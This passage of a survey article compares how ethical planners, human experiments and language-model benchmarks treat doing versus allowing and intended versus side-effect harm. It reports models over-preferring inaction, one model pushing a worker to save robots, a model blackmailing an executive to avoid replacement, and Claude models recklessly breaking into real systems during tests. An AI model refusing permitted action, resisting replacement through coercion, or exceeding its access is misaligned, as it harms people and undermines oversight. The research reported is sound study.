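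### Later planners

Later work mostly looks for simpler tests that an ordinary planner can use. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) treat a plan as causing a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. For each bad fact, they add a marker to the planning task that records whether one of the agent's actions produced the fact, and they add a goal condition that either the fact or its marker is false. The planner can then search for harmless plans without checking any subsets.

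This test gives the right answer about Sassan, because Victim's death is an effect of his shot whatever Baxter would have done. But it misses harm that arrives through automatic events. In Lindner and colleagues' model of the switch, the trolley's movement kills the workman and pulling the lever only moves the lever, so the test would not count the pull as a cause of his death. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by making the workman's fate a direct effect of pulling, so the modeller has already decided what the agent causes.

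Their system also answers questions such as "Why this plan and not that one?" by constructing the alternative and comparing the two under a chosen principle. In a user study, its explanations helped people understand the principles behind a robot's plan, and the comparisons sometimes worked better than plain explanations.

In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model does part of the modeller's work. The user provides a planning problem and some general principles, and the model drafts rules that mark features such as dishonesty as good or bad. The user reviews the rules, ranks them by priority, and checks the code that the model writes from them before a planner produces the plan. Someone still has to check whether the rules leave out a harm.

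## How people, language models and published model rules draw the distinctions

Designers of ethical planners and logic programs usually check their work against two verdicts, that the agent may pull the lever and that it may not push the man. Psychologists have measured how many people share these verdicts and which features of the cases affect their judgments. Computer scientists have since tested language models on similar cases, and some developers publish written rules that bear on the same distinctions.

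### Matched cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, gave trolley cases to about 5,000 website visitors. In their version of the switch case, 89% said that Denise, a passenger on the runaway train, may turn it onto the side track. In the footbridge case, only 11% said that Frank may shove the heavy man. The gap held across sexes, ages, religions and levels of education, though everyone in the sample read English.

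Frank uses the man as a means, but he also touches him and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote a second pair of cases in which both agents only throw a switch. For Ned, hitting one person is the means of saving the five, and for Oscar it is a side effect. Approval was 56% for Ned's act and 72% for Oscar's. The difference between means and side effect alone changed approval by 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for the first pair. A program that forbids every harmful means would forbid Ned's act, which most people approved of.

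Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also use their model to explain how permissible people find an act, based on the utilities of the outcomes and the inferred intention. Frank and Ned each save five by using one person, so these two inputs are the same for both, yet approval differs by 45 points. To explain this difference, the model would have to give the push its own negative value, as Lindner and colleagues did when they gave *push* a value of −1.

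Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, separated these features more systematically. Their 332 volunteers rated harmful acts and omissions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In one set of cases, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a boxcar, which slows the boxcar and saves five people. Jeff gets the same result by not pulling a lever that would keep the man from falling. Frank pushes the man. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man onto that track in front of it. Comparing Evan with Jeff isolates action versus omission, comparing him with Frank isolates physical contact, and comparing him with Dennis isolates harm as a means versus harm as a side effect.

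There were 18 such pairs, six for each feature. In all 18, participants rated the action, the harm used as a means or the harm by contact as worse, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. They then had to explain some of the ratings that fitted these patterns.

| | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference in rating | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
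| Smallest and largest difference | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Explanations that could account for the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Explanations that admitted uncertainty | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Explanations that denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |

Some participants who could not explain a rating said they had clicked the wrong button, or assumed facts that the story ruled out. A developer who collected people's stated moral principles would probably get a rule about doing and allowing, but miss the one about intention. The developer would also hear about physical contact, which is not part of either doctrine. People often cited contact but were reluctant to endorse it as a moral reason.

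Cushman and Young (2011) found that the action and means distinctions also affect nonmoral judgements, and seem to influence moral judgements through them. This fits the formal accounts, which first classify what the agent caused or aimed at and then apply a moral rule.

### Side effects that people call intentional

Another well-known experiment suggests that moral judgements also influence judgements about intention. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In both, the chairman of a company approves a new programme because it will raise profits, and says he doesn't care at all about its effect on the environment. When the programme would harm the environment, 82% said that he harmed it intentionally. When it would help the environment, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

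A second story gave similar results. A lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill orders a squad to the top, and the order moves the soldiers either into the line of fire or out of it. When it put them in danger, 77% of people said he did so intentionally, and when it rescued them, 30% did. Across both experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional.

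If the chairman values the profits at 10 and the environment at 0, approving the programme scores 10 and rejecting it scores 0. These scores would be the same if the environment were going to be harmed anyway, so he would still approve the programme, and on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he does not intend the harm. The scores are also the same when the programme helps the environment, so he does not intend the help either. On Ashton's definition, he obliquely intends both effects because both are certain. Any definition that uses only the causal structure and the agent's own beliefs and values must treat the two stories alike, but most people judge them differently.

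People's answers about intention may already contain some of the moral judgement that intention is meant to explain. Relying on them in double effect therefore risks the same circularity as relying on duty-based defaults to distinguish doing from allowing.

Knobe's result may pose only a limited problem for double effect, which concerns what an agent intends. His participants judged what the chairman did intentionally, which Bratman treats as a separate question. Participants in Kleiman-Weiner's study judged whether the agent threw the switch *in order to* kill, and presumably few people would say that the chairman started the programme in order to harm the environment. Knobe later noted that two critics, Adams and Steadman, did not dispute his claim about ordinary language. McGuire (2014) does dispute it, arguing that the effect may appear only when people judge thought experiments, which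 would make it an artefact of the method.

### Language models that prefer inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested language models for this bias with 13 pairs of stories and found that it was stronger than in people.

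*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test built from 218 scenarios, each written in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver to decide, and the model must say whether to have the friend kill it. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the model must say whether to stop him. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no, and someone who thinks it should live will answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, because the model recommends inaction both times although the outcomes are opposite, and they count two yeses as action bias.

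| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Consistent about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
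| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Lee and colleagues tested two sizes of model in three families, and in each family the larger model showed less omission bias. The reported rates are higher than they would be for an ordinary mix of dilemmas, because the study kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. For eight of the models, the average rate was 30% on these scenarios and 17% on a random selection.

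Answering no to both versions of a question is not always a mistake. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing could say that telling the friend to kill the deer makes its death partly the speaker's doing, while not stopping the friend only allows it. But the doctrine could not justify the same pattern in another of Lee and colleagues' examples, where a model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled but advises against arranging it if it isn't, because the patient's risks and benefits are the same in both cases and nobody is harming anyone.

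The wording of the prompt also changed the rate of omission bias. On average across the eight models, the rate fell from 30% to 14% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 21% when the model first had to state a moral principle. It rose to 40% when the model had to argue against its first answer, and to 57% when it had to imagine the reverse situation. The two prompts that reduced omission bias also raised action bias, from 6% to 14% and 11% respectively, so they partly replaced one bias with the other.

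### Trained habit or moral distinction

Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, first without guidance and then with a ranked list of moral rules to follow. Without guidance, every model except Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on a list that puts avoiding direct physical harm above reducing the number of people harmed. Singh and colleagues warn that scores on different lists are not comparable, which weakens this result.

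In the trolley problem, all ten models pulled the lever to save five people in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing a bystander, nine models chose inaction in more than half of runs, even under instructions that ranked minimizing deaths first. Most also let five patients die instead of killing a healthy person for his organs, again despite those instructions.

Singh and colleagues think safety training taught the models to avoid outputs that look harmful, which only resembles following a moral principle. They cite Cheung and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning a model to be a chatbot can produce omission bias. Refusals explain little of the pattern, since nine of the ten models refused less than 2.6% of prompts. The tenth, GPT-OSS 20B, refused 19%, and the benchmark scored each refusal as a choice to let the default outcome happen.

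The split between the lever and the push matches the human verdicts, but trolley problems are common in the text that models learn from, and the two cases differ in physical contact as well as in whether the harm is a means. A better test would use pairs like Ned and Oscar, or Evan and Jeff, in unfamiliar settings. It would also include cases where acting harms nobody, since a model that still prefers inaction there is not applying the doctrine of doing and allowing. On present evidence, a trained habit seems to explain the preference for inaction better than the doctrine does, mainly because the preference varies so much with the prompt and appears where the doctrine gives no reason for it. A model's failure to state the principle would not settle whether it follows it, because most people can't state the principle about intention either. None of these studies tested the largest models available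 in late 2026.

Command-R 7B, one of the CORDA models, showed the opposite failure. Its instructions were to prioritize preventing harm to humans over preventing harm to robots, but it chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots. It explained that the robots could go on to rescue people.

Studies that call a model's reasoning "deontological" may not be about doing and allowing. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups to save. Another model sorted the stated reasons into 16 types. Saving the most lives counted as consequentialist, while treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable counted as deontological. None of the types concerned the difference between killing and letting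 die, and both options were choices about whom to save.

Samway and colleagues found that models lean more towards consequentialist reasons when they explain a decision already made than when they reason before deciding. The share of consequentialist reasons minus the share of deontological ones averaged 0.23 for explanations given afterwards and 0.05 for reasoning beforehand. Reasoning first also led models to save the larger group more often. So, as with people, the explanation a model gives afterwards does not reliably show how it decided.

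Further training on human preferences made three open models (Tülu 3 70B, OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 2 32B) more deontological and a fourth, Instella 3B, more consequentialist. Five of six models trained to reason at length were more consequentialist than their ordinary counterparts.

### Agents that act

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has agents act in moral dilemmas instead of answering questions about them. It contains 98 small grid worlds where an agent moves about, pulls levers and pushes people while heading for a goal. In one, the agent can do nothing and let a trolley kill five people, flip a switch so that the trolley kills three, or push one bystander into the trolley's path.

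They score behaviour against a ranked list of norms. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm has a weight large enough that a small gain on it outweighs everything below it. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. Avoiding personal harm scores 1 if the agent pushes nobody and 0 if it pushes someone. Minimizing deaths scores 1 minus the number of deaths divided by 5. The weighted averages are as follows.

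| Choice | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranked first | Minimizing deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The norm separates pushing from everything else instead of separating doing from allowing, because flipping the switch kills three people but breaks no rule about personal harm. When the norm comes first, the agent loses only 0.002 by letting two more people die.

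Rosen and colleagues trained several agents in these worlds. With avoiding personal harm ranked first, an agent penalized for breaking the norms scored 0.931 in this world. The same algorithm scored 0.413 when its reward depended only on reaching the goal quickly and unharmed, and an agent moving at random scored 0.467. In a version where the agent could sacrifice itself, random movement scored 0.955, so a high score need not reflect any sensitivity to norms. Rosen and colleagues leave norms about responsibility and counterfactuals to future work.

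Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms so that the model could protect its goal only by doing the harm, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid being replaced. Any harm it did was therefore a means of protecting its goal, and if it refused, it let the goal fail.

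In the study, the model first compared goals with goals and harms with harms, which placed each on a scale of importance or severity. Added together, the two scales explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards harm in conflicts not used for fitting. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm barely improved this. The model seems to trade the goal against the harm, with no absolute bar on harmful means. A secular version of double effect also permits such trades, but it requires a stronger justification for a harm used as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. Testing whether the model makes this distinction would require versions of the conflicts in which the harm is a side effect, which the study does not have.

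The model's probability of choosing the harm depended heavily on the response format. Across 94 conflicts set in short stories, it was 38% when the model picked one of two labels, 48% when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% when it had to call a software tool.

In a simulated mailbox where the agent acted over several steps, it did the harm in 45% of runs when the prompt stated that only the harmful act would save the goal. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to work this out, and to 3% when it also had to find the relevant messages. In 84% of the runs in this last condition, the agent neither did the harm nor declined to do it. These agents did not refrain from the harm in Belnap's sense, because they never reached the choice. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm.

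In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests had acted recklessly by discounting evidence that the systems were real. Recklessness, one of the grades of guilt in Broersen's logic, falls between intending a harm and merely causing it.

### Rules that developers write

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill on a mass scale. The prohibitions limit Claude's own actions and do not give it the goal of stopping others from making such weapons. They apply even if obeying one now would lead to Claude being retrained to break it later. Persson would call a human agent who acted this way self-indulgent.

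Refusing to act never breaks any of these prohibitions, so Claude can always obey them all at once. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle likewise always permits a plan with no actions. A model that answered no to everything in OMIT would also pass. To guard against blanket refusal, the constitution adds that refusing can be wrong for other reasons.

Under the constitution, Claude should weigh costs and benefits in everything outside the absolute prohibitions. The constitution sets a higher standard for harms that Claude causes directly than for harms that come about through someone else's free choice, and discourages Claude from stepping in uninvited to prevent harm. This is close to the doctrine of doing and allowing, with a separate allowance for other people's choices. Intention plays a smaller part. The absolute prohibitions apply when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that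 it is breaking one, even if that isn't its aim. This resembles oblique intent, but with a lower threshold than virtual certainty.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its versions from late 2025, also limits intervention by telling the model not to act as an enforcer of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. It treats side effects mainly as a question of consent. The model should consider whether its actions might have effects that the people it works for would not want, prefer methods that do less damage or are easier to reverse, and tell those people about the risk if it is unsure they would approve. Kovalenko and Redchych's agents follow a similar rule by asking before they do anything irreversible. Neither rule depends on whether the effect is a means or a side effect. The person who approves a side effect may also not be the one who suffers it, so only the Spec's separate rules against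 causing harm protect anyone else.
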